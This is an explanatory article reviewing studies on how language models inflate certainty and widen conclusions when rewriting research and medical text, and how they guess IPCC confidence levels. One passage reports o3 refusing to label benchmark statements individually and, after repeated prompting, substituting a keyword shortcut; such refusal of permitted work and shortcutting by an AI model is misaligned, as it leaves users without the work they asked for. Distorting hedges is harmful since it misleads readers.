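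| Model | News: inflated | News: deflated | X-ray: inflated | X-ray: deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
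| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger models distorted certainty less in some families but not in others. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for the smallest Claude model to 55.7% for the largest, mostly because the larger ones inflated certainty less. GPT-5.4 distorted slightly more than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. In medical paraphrasing, larger models were not consistently better.

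GPT-5.4 is the clearest exception to the general tendency to raise certainty, because it lowered the certainty of news findings twice as often as it raised it. GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Since GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, it might have underestimated the distortion in its own rewrites, but the separate classifier also found that it distorted news findings the least and lowered their certainty more often than it raised it.

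Llama 3.3 70B is another exception, but a less certain one. The judge rated its versions of X-ray sentences as deflated more often than inflated, but the classifier labeled 11.8% of the paraphrases as inflated and 1.2% as deflated. The result may depend more on the method of measurement than on Llama.

### Hedged and confident sources

Rewording can't make a sentence sound much more certain if it already sounds certain, or much less certain if it is already very tentative. To find out whether this explains the imbalance, Belem and colleagues ranked the scientific findings by how certain they sounded and compared the 100 least certain with the 100 most certain. If this limit were the whole explanation, models would make the tentative findings sound more certain about as often as they made the confident ones sound less certain.

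All the models except GPT-5.4 nano inflated the certainty of 50 to 75% of the tentative scientific findings but deflated only 20 to 50% of the confident ones. In the X-ray sentences, the models inflated 25 to 30% of the uncertain sentences, and all except Llama deflated fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite even strengthened about a fifth of the scientific findings that were already confident.

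An average over all texts therefore understates the problem for tentative sentences, those with words such as "may", "suggest" and "possible". Readers most need the qualification in these sentences.

### The comparison with human journalists

Science journalists also drop hedges, so a model that drops them when writing news might only be imitating journalists. Each scientific finding in the study came with a sentence from a real news story about the same result. The judge measured a certainty distortion of 23.9% between the original findings and these human sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3% for the five models' news versions.

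This comparison gives a useful indication of scale, but it was not controlled. The journalists worked from whole papers and perhaps interviews, wrote for their own readers and editors, and were not asked to rewrite a particular sentence. They may have had good reasons to present a finding more strongly or more cautiously than that sentence did. The researchers also kept only news sentences that earlier annotators had rated as close matches to the finding, which may have removed some of the worst human distortions. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions.

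### Repeated paraphrasing

Text often passes through several rewrites. One model may summarize a report for a memo, and another may then shorten the memo for an email. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first round of paraphrasing, but inflation kept growing in X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Deflation hardly grew and stayed under 15% for four of the five models. Once a sentence had become more certain than its source, later paraphrases seldom reversed the change.

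One chain began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present" and then "are present". The first change looks harmless, and an editor who compared each version only with the previous one might accept both. The loss of uncertainty is obvious only in comparison with the original.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many uncertainty words as the scientific findings, 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54. The results may have differed between the two kinds of text because a model has more chances in each round to weaken a hedge when there are more of them. The researchers did not test this, for example by varying the number of hedges within one kind of text.

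### Whole documents

People usually ask models to summarize or rewrite whole documents rather than single sentences. In this part of the study, models paraphrased or summarized 500 academic abstracts from 2020, and paraphrased or simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched the claims in each output with those in the source, then compared their certainty. Claims the model left out did not count.

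Certainty shifted in 15 to 25% of the matched claims in academic abstracts. Models inflated certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they deflated it, a much larger imbalance than for single sentences. In the X-ray reports, only 2 to 5% of the matched sentences shifted. The researchers did not check this version of the judge against human annotators, so these numbers are more tentative than the others.

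Even the lower rates can affect many documents. If a model changes the certainty of one claim in five, and the changes are independent, a five-claim summary has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one altered claim (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found much heavier losses in medical documents. They collected 1,200 excerpts and reports with 9,184 diagnoses or other findings, each with a cue to how sure the doctor was. They sorted the cues into five levels, with "likely" and "probable" in one level and "possible", "may" and "cannot exclude" in a weaker one. These levels are closer to an official likelihood scale than a general impression of confidence would be, though they have no numbers.

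Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for patients. They omitted 45 to 67% of the findings. Of the findings they included, only 34 to 46% kept their original level of certainty, while 38 to 45% lost the wording that marked them as uncertain and became definite statements. The models almost never added doubt. They did worse when writing for patients, who are least able to notice the change.

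Both studies tested Claude Haiku, which had a distortion rate of 3.4% on the X-ray reports but lost more than half the cues in the other collection. Much of this gap must come from how the studies counted. Belem and colleagues divided by all matched sentences, and most sentences in an X-ray report describe something plainly visible, such as clear lungs, so they express no doubt that a model could lose. Du and colleagues counted only findings with a cue, in documents they had selected for a variety of cues.

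Their figure may also be too high. They searched automatically for listed words, and when two of the authors checked a sample of the source documents, the search had extracted the finding and its cue correctly 82% of the time. More than a third of the cues are plain negations such as "no evidence of". If a patient's version read "you don't have pneumonia" and the search missed that wording, it might have counted a faithful sentence as a lost cue. The real rate for hedged findings in a medical document probably lies between the two results.

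### Telling the model to preserve certainty

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to the prompts for the scientific findings. The first told the model to preserve the meaning, the second not to hallucinate, and the third to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text".

With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two reduced the number of shifts, but models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. Only the third, an explicit request to preserve certainty, made inflation and deflation about equally common.

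About 40% of the rewrites were still either more certain or less certain than their sources. Balanced errors are an improvement for someone who studies thousands of texts, because the average certainty is then about right. They don't help the reader of one briefing, because a flood forecast that sounds too certain isn't corrected by a drought forecast that sounds too tentative.

A similar instruction had a larger effect in the medical documents. Du and colleagues told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain and not to add their own interpretations. The share of findings that kept their original level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, to between 43% and 63%. Between 24% and 40% of findings still became definite claims.

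Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at recognizing levels of certainty than at preserving them in summaries. In a separate test, Du and colleagues gave it the definitions of the five levels and asked it to classify individual findings. It chose the right level 78.4% of the time, although it had the most trouble with "probable" and "possible". When it summarized without special instructions, it kept the right level in fewer than half of the findings. The researchers suggest that models can identify uncertainty but prioritize short, fluent text when they rewrite.

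It may work better to have one model reword the text and another check its certainty. Belem and colleagues propose, but did not test, having a second model compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that alter the certainty. The second model would presumably miss some subtle shifts, as their judge did, but a person can also make this comparison for the few sentences that matter most in a briefing.

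Models can also inflate certainty when given a narrower request. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in meaning, stance and vocabulary and did not measure certainty, but one of its examples shows such a change. A student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When prompted to revise the essay for grammar, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps".

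### Possible causes

Shortening explains part of the inflation. A model that compresses a sentence can drop a hedge such as "the evidence suggests" and keep the main claim. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to be inflated. But news rewriting still produced more inflation than paraphrasing after they adjusted for length, and several models inflated about half of the news versions that were within one word of the original length. In those cases the model must have replaced a weaker expression with a stronger one.

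Chance is unlikely to explain the distortion. Models normally pick each word partly at random from the probable candidates, but when the researchers made them always choose the most probable word, distortion increased, mainly through more inflation. The stronger wording therefore seems to be the models' default.

A model might also strengthen claims it believes and weaken those it doubts, as ChatGPT seemed to do in the two headlines from the 2024 study by Belem and colleagues. In the new study, the researchers asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific finding and compared the answers with the shifts in certainty. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1). This is better evidence than two headlines, but it covers only published scientific findings, and the effect may be stronger for claims that a model firmly rejects.

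Genre conventions are a more plausible cause. Science news tends to present findings confidently, while radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt. A model that has learned both styles would inflate certainty most when it writes news and less when it rewords an X-ray report, and the results matched this pattern. But genre can't fully explain the inflation, since models also overstated the certainty of scientific findings when they only had to paraphrase them, and kept inflating the certainty of X-ray sentences over successive rounds.

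The remaining possible explanation is preference training, in which people judge which answers are better and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) compared models before and after such training. According to Belem and colleagues' summary, a preference for expressions of certainty emerged after the training, and the people judging the answers had penalized expressions of uncertainty. It would make sense for a model trained this way to remove doubt from other people's sentences too.

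However, in those experiments the models answered questions, so they expressed their own certainty rather than someone else's. Preference training also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4, which has presumably had plenty of it, deflated news findings more often than it inflated them. A direct test would have the same model reword the same texts before and after preference training. Until someone runs that test, shortening is the only contributor with solid evidence, and genre fits the remaining pattern better than belief does.

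### Hedging in published abstracts

If researchers use models to polish their papers, the effect should be visible in the literature. The most direct evidence comes from *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025), which compares abstracts before and after revision by GPT. The revised versions contained about a third fewer hedge words with every prompt tested.

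Hedging has also declined in published work in some fields. In machine-learning abstracts, *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" stayed almost exactly as common. This would be consistent with models removing hedges without adding assertive language. In civil and environmental engineering, hedging has declined sharply since about 2024, and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found the decline concentrated in abstracts that were probably written with a model's help.

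*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that after the release of ChatGPT, hedging decreased in preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased in preprints on medRxiv, a server for the health sciences. Such trends are weaker evidence than the experiments because word counts can't show whether a particular claim should have been hedged, and hedging also changes for other reasons, such as stronger results or new journal requirements.

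### From hedged prose to defined terms

These experiments used ordinary hedged prose, not sentences with official scale terms, so the results don't show how often a model would misreport an IPCC finding or an intelligence judgement. That rate could be higher or lower.

It could be higher because a general measure of certainty is too coarse to catch some mistakes in the use of an official scale. If a model changes "likely" to "probably", most readers will notice no difference in confidence, and the judge would presumably call it a tie. In an IPCC text, however, this is blurring, because "probably" isn't in the table. Changing "very likely" to "highly likely" would also sound the same, but it replaces a defined IPCC term with one from the British yardstick.

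Models may change the degree of certainty less often when a text uses scale terms, because these terms are easier to recognize. A model may copy a bracketed label such as "high confidence" but reword a "may" in the middle of a sentence. A user can also list the terms in the prompt and tell the model not to change them, which is much more precise than asking it to preserve the degree of certainty. A program could then check whether each term is still there, but confirming that the term still belongs to the same claim would take a closer reading.

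Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. These may well follow instructions more closely. But the larger models in the study didn't consistently preserve certainty better than the smaller ones, so it would be risky to assume without testing that the problem has gone away. Such a test should also check whether rewrites extend a finding to people or places that the original research never covered, which can happen even when they keep every hedge.

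## How conclusions widen when models summarize research

A summary widens a conclusion when it applies a result to more people, places or times than the researchers studied. Widening differs from inflation because a claim can become broader without sounding more certain. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and found that most of the models widened conclusions.

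In one of their examples, the summary made the claim both broader and more tentative. A trial of patients who had hip or knee replacements for osteoarthritis found that aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. "Suggests" adds a hedge, but the summary omits the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis, and it turns a past result into a general claim about the two drugs.

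### Three kinds of widening

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalized if it had at least one of three features:

- It is a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word such as "many" or a figure such as "75%". An example is "parental warmth is protective".
- It is in the present tense. The past tense ties a result to the people in the study.
- It recommends an action, as in "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients", where the source only describes a finding.

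The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science and psychology journals such as *Nature*. Some also summarized 100 full medical articles. Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the first two.

The coding compares a summary's conclusions only with those of its source, so it does not assess whether a wider conclusion would be justified. Utrecht University's press statement about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, goes further and reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is the share of summaries with conclusions wider than the source's, under the worst combination of model and prompt, and does not measure accuracy.

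Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did. The simple prompt only asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
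|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Models seldom made the opposite error. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three.

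### The comparison with expert-written summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries written for clinicians by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times the odds for the articles and 4.85 times the odds for the expert summaries. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so a clinical paper can be shortened without widening its conclusions.

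Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table provides an example. ChatGPT-4o generalized in 65 of 100 summaries with the simple prompt, compared with 20 of the 100 abstracts:

odds ratio = (65 / 35) ÷ (20 / 80) ≈ 7.4

The study's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will take to mean that five times as many of the models' summaries contained a generalized conclusion. But when an outcome is common, as it is here, an odds ratio overstates the ratio between the two shares of summaries. If 30% of the expert summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little more than double. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how much wider the conclusions were, or whether they were wrong.

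The odds ratio of 4.85 is an average over models with very different results. Four of the six sets of article summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, used through ChatGPT or directly, and the other two came from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which did best on the abstracts, was not included in this comparison.

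*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reported a more favorable result for Claude Sonnet. Headache specialists rated its summaries 9.12 out of 10 for correctness, compared with 9.14 for summaries written by experts. But they rated correctness in general, and a reader can easily give high marks to a summary that omits a dose or a time limit.

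### Prompts, temperature and models

Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 compared with the simple prompt. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt never mentioned scope. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers have their software request summaries in the past tense, but they did not test this.

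A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks words. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. In the paraphrasing experiments by Belem and colleagues, however, always choosing the most probable word led to more shifts in certainty. A low temperature might therefore widen conclusions less often but inflate their certainty more often, although the two studies used different models and tasks. Many chatbot users can't change the setting.

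Most of the newer models widened conclusions more than the older ones. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but this is limited evidence that they preserve the scope of conclusions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40 summaries, twice the number of abstracts that did. ChatGPT-4.5 generalized in 41, and its difference from the abstracts was significant.

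### Is widening an error?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts the counts but disputes what they mean. Grawitch argues that abstracts are among the most cautious and constrained parts of a paper, so a study that uses them as the standard will count any interpretation as a mistake. Readers expect a summary to interpret a finding, as researchers do in their discussion sections. On this view, the study measures how closely models stick to a text, without distinguishing exaggeration from reasonable inference.

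The study's data partly support the objection. Generalized conclusions already appeared in 88 of the 100 science abstracts, but in only 20 of the 100 medical ones. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo raised the science count only to 91 but the medical count to 50. Leading medical journals often report results in the past tense, so some of the measured widening must come from models not following this convention.

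It is less clear that abstracts are especially cautious. The 2026 study *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* found that a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study tested only one model on journals from one publisher, and measured the strength of the results rather than their scope.

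Changing the tense or quantifier also affects what readers infer. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people how broadly various research conclusions applied. Laypeople read generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A layperson may therefore apply a generic to everyone when a scientist would see it as harmless shorthand.

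Some changes are hard to defend as interpretation. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and it added a claim about safety, which the trial's conclusion did not mention.

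### Evidence from newer systems

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment on models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch tried the experiment's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same widening, but this was an informal check on a single article.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest large study. Seven systems searched for sources and wrote research reports, and a model then scored each main conclusion from 1 to 5 for how far it went beyond the cited evidence. On the largest set of questions, 27% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or higher, which the researchers consider materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring pattern was "scope expansion". For example, some image models had shown savings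 in particular comparisons, but a report claimed that the whole class was much more efficient.

These scores combine breadth with strength, so they don't give a rate for widening alone. They may also be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. But they make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared in newer models, and they weaken the 2025 advice to prefer Claude.

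The systems rarely read the sources they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 25%, a much larger drop than either step produced alone.

Some newer models narrow claims when asked to make a text easier to defend. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened 38% of the claims or limited them to the tested settings, and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, the models added hardly any unsupported qualifications. Whether a model widens or narrows a claim may depend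 heavily on the task.

### How widening makes a correct "likely" false

A likelihood term applies to a particular claim, often with a stated region, period and emissions scenario. If a model widens the claim, the term may no longer fit it, even when the model copies the term exactly.

In 2013, the IPCC found that greenhouse gases likely contributed between 0.5 and 1.3°C of global warming from 1951 to 2010. A model might shorten this to "Greenhouse gases have likely caused between 0.5 and 1.3°C of warming." Without the dates, a reader will take this as the total so far, which also includes warming before 1951 and after 2010.

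If those other years added exactly 0.5°C, the total is between 0.5 and 1.3°C only when the contribution from 1951 to 2010 was between 0 and 0.8°C. If the original range had a 66% chance of being right, with the probability spread in a bell curve around its midpoint, 0.9°C, the chance of that is about 39%. This is "about as likely as not" in the IPCC's table, so "likely" is now false even though no certainty word has changed.

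A summary can widen the same sentence in other ways. "Greenhouse gases likely warm the planet by 0.5 to 1.3°C" gives neither a period nor an amount of gas, so it has no definite probability. "Every country has likely warmed by 0.5 to 1.3°C" applies a global average to each country. "Governments should plan for 0.5 to 1.3°C of warming" turns an estimate of past warming into a forecast.

If maize yields have a 70% chance of falling in each of two regions, the chance that they fall in both is between 40% and 70%, depending on how closely the two declines are linked. It is 49% if they are independent. A summary that merges two "likely" findings into "yields will likely fall in both regions" may therefore be wrong.

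A summary can also widen a conclusion by leaving out the scenario it depends on. Suppose the chance of a decline is 75% with high emissions and 40% with low emissions. "Likely" is correct only for high emissions, and calculating an overall probability requires knowing how probable each scenario is.

Confidence levels depend on scope too, because the evidence may be robust for one region and limited for another. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) applies this principle to research briefings. Its rules let a narrow conclusion keep its strength label as long as the wording stays within what the studies measured.

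A program that only checks whether "likely" and "high confidence" are still there would miss all of these errors. A second model might also miss them. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change in meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly judged the meaning to be the same in 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, but in 60 of 77 when the surrounding text had also been reworded.

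A checklist that included scope, frequency and certainty reduced this to 1 of 78. Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80 with the same checklist, and Kaliutau did not test whether the checklist makes models reject faithful rewrites. For an IPCC finding, the checklist should also include the region, period and scenario, so that the checker has to compare each with the source.

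## Guessing the IPCC's confidence level from the statement alone

If a rewrite drops the IPCC's confidence level, a language model asked to restore it from the statement alone has to guess. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) introduced a test of such guesses. Without web search, the best general-purpose models have chosen the right level for about half of the statements, and most models have guessed too high on average.

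### The dataset

The ClimateX dataset contains 8,094 statements from the three main volumes of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, which cover the physical science, impacts and mitigation of climate change. A program collected sentences that ended with a confidence level in brackets. The researchers removed this label and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. The IPCC's scale also has a "very low" level, but such statements rarely reach the final reports. According to the dataset's documentation, *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, the program found none that ended with this label in brackets.

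One test statement predicts that over the next 2,000 years "global mean sea level will rise by about 2 to 3 m" if the world limits warming to 1.5°C, and gives higher ranges for 2°C and 5°C. "Will rise" sounds certain, and without the label, nothing in the statement shows that the IPCC had only low confidence in this finding.

The researchers set aside 300 statements for testing and edited them by hand. For example, they split 19 sentences whose parts had different confidence levels and added context to 23 that were hard to understand alone. The test set has 50 low-confidence statements, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. Random guessing among the four levels would score 25%, and always answering "high" (or always "medium") would score 33.3%.

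### GPT-4's guesses in 2023

The first experiment, in June 2023, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL. GPT-4 did best, choosing the right level for 44.3% of the statements with instructions alone and 47.0% when the prompt also included four solved examples, one for each level. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists scored 36.2%, barely better than always answering "high".

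The table shows GPT-4's results with the solved examples. In the averages, low counts as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3.

| Correct level | Statements | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: average guess | Volunteers: average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 50 | 10% | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 100 | 61% | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 100 | 66% | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high (3) | 50 | 18% | 1.98 | 1.88 |

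Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models are overconfident about low- and medium-confidence statements. "Overconfident" here means that a model overestimates the IPCC's confidence, not that it is too sure of its own answer.

Some of this overestimation is unavoidable, because no guess can be lower than "low". Likewise, any wrong guess for a "very high" statement must be too low. GPT-4 mostly stayed in the middle of the scale, choosing "medium" or "high" for about 270 of the 300 statements and "low" for only six.

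The two middle levels are a fairer test of whether guesses lean upward. Someone who picked "medium" and "high" equally often at random would guess, on average, 0.5 too high on medium statements and 0.5 too low on high ones. GPT-4 guessed 0.41 too high on medium statements and 0.12 too low on high ones, so it leaned upward. The volunteers leaned upward slightly more.

The models may also have memorized some of the answers. The IPCC published the volume on physical science before GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended, and the other two volumes afterwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo distinguished the levels about twice as well in the earlier volume. Lacombe and colleagues think this strongly suggests recall, but they caution that the volumes also cover different subjects, and the model may have learned more about some of them in training.

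### Small gains from newer models

*LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), a study from Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory, tested four later OpenAI models on ClimateX: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did better than the earlier models, but the highest accuracy was only 51.33%.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth followed up their own work with *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which reports a score of 48.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reasons before it answers. With 300 statements, a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points, so the rise from 47.0% to 48.7% or 51.3% could be due to chance. Nobody seems to have published ClimateX results for models released in 2026.

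RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model with 355 million parameters, did better than all of these. It scored 53.7% after Lacombe and colleagues trained it on the labeled statements outside the test set. A single sentence must therefore contain some clues that general-purpose models miss. However, RoBERTa may have seen a few of the test statements with their labels, because the IPCC often repeats findings within a report and ClimateX includes at least one sentence twice.

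OpenAI's o3 refused to label all 300 statements one by one. After repeated prompting, it wrote a short program that labeled them by keyword, assigning high confidence to sentences with "very likely", medium to those with "suggest" and low to those with "unlikely". The program scored 40.7%, higher than the volunteers' score.

These rules merge likelihood with confidence. For example, the program would choose "low" for an outcome that the IPCC called unlikely with high confidence. "Likely" doesn't imply high confidence either. The IPCC gave medium confidence to the ClimateX statement "Mid-latitude storm tracks have likely shifted poleward in both hemispheres since the 1980s". The program's score suggests that such words are useful clues on average, so a model could learn the same shortcut and do fairly well on the test without understanding the difference between the two scales.

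### What longer reasoning changed

Some models let users set a "thinking budget", a limit on how much text the model may write for itself before it answers. The budget is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lacombe and colleagues varied it for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Accuracy on ClimateX |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 | up to 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
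| 24,576 (the maximum) | 41.7% |

The guesses also moved upward. Without reasoning, the average guess was 6% above the correct average. At 384 tokens it was 21.3% above.

The paper's abstract claims that larger budgets "consistently" make calibration worse, but the results support a narrower conclusion. They come from one model, which was as accurate with the maximum budget as with none. The early gain of 3.3 points amounts to ten statements and may be chance. The drop from 45.0% to 35.7% is less likely to be chance, although comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the difference. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) later described the result more broadly, as a finding about "models", and did not mention that accuracy recovered.

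A second dataset gave some support. It contains 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in choosing the class fell from 66.9% to 62.4%, and its overestimation rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

Research is mixed on whether reasoning helps models judge how sure to be of their own answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that moderate reasoning budgets can be worse than no reasoning or very large budgets. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), a model started out unsure and grew more confident as it reasoned, but its answer was wrong. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its chances of being right less accurately after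 solving logic problems than before. But *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models less overconfident on problems with many solutions.

On ClimateX, reasoning cannot supply studies that the statement doesn't mention. A model can use its reasoning to recall relevant research, but it can also use it to argue for a finding that sounds plausible. Such arguments would explain why the guessed confidence levels rose, though the experiment did not test this.

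### Did web search find evidence or the answer?

Web search raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that models err mainly because they lack the right evidence, and that they almost always choose the correct level once they have it.

A simpler explanation is that the models found the labeled sentences. The IPCC's reports are free online, and each test statement appears in them, followed by its confidence level. The researchers do not mention blocking these pages.

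This is a known problem with tests that allow web access. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that search tools from the company Perplexity retrieved copies of about 3% of the questions in one widely used exam for AI models, along with the answers. The copies were on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. The US standards agency, NIST, also describes internet access as a common cause of such contamination.

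ClimateX is also on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that Gemini's search tool almost never returned links to that site. The IPCC reports are therefore the more likely source.

The score is also suspiciously high for a judgement based on evidence. Confidence levels are partly a matter of opinion, so even experts might not match the published labels 89% of the time. A better test would block the IPCC's reports and every page that quotes them, or limit the search to pages published before the reports.

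A model asked to restore a lost confidence label should look for the original sentence. The search result is encouraging for that use, but it does not show that models can assess climate evidence.

### Giving models the evidence directly

A single sentence rarely describes the evidence behind its confidence level, so a model may score low on ClimateX only because it lacked this information. Lu (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* by giving models the passage in which the IPCC discusses the evidence for a conclusion.

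Lu collected 612 conclusions from the same IPCC reports and kept only the low, medium and high confidence levels, which makes the task easier than ClimateX's. The version without evidence gave models the conclusion and its section heading.

| | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |
| Always "high" | about 55% | about 55% |

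All three models did better with the evidence, and GPT-4o improved the most, so missing information explains part of the poor results. But even with the evidence, the two better models chose the wrong level for about a third of the conclusions. Without the evidence, they did hardly better than always answering "high", although Lu describes their scores as substantially above that baseline.

Lu also asked the models to write a conclusion from the evidence, with confidence levels where appropriate. GPT-4o graded the results and gave the levels an average of at least 4.87 out of 5 for every model. These grades are hard to believe, since the same models often chose the wrong level in the first task, where GPT-4o itself was right only 58% of the time.

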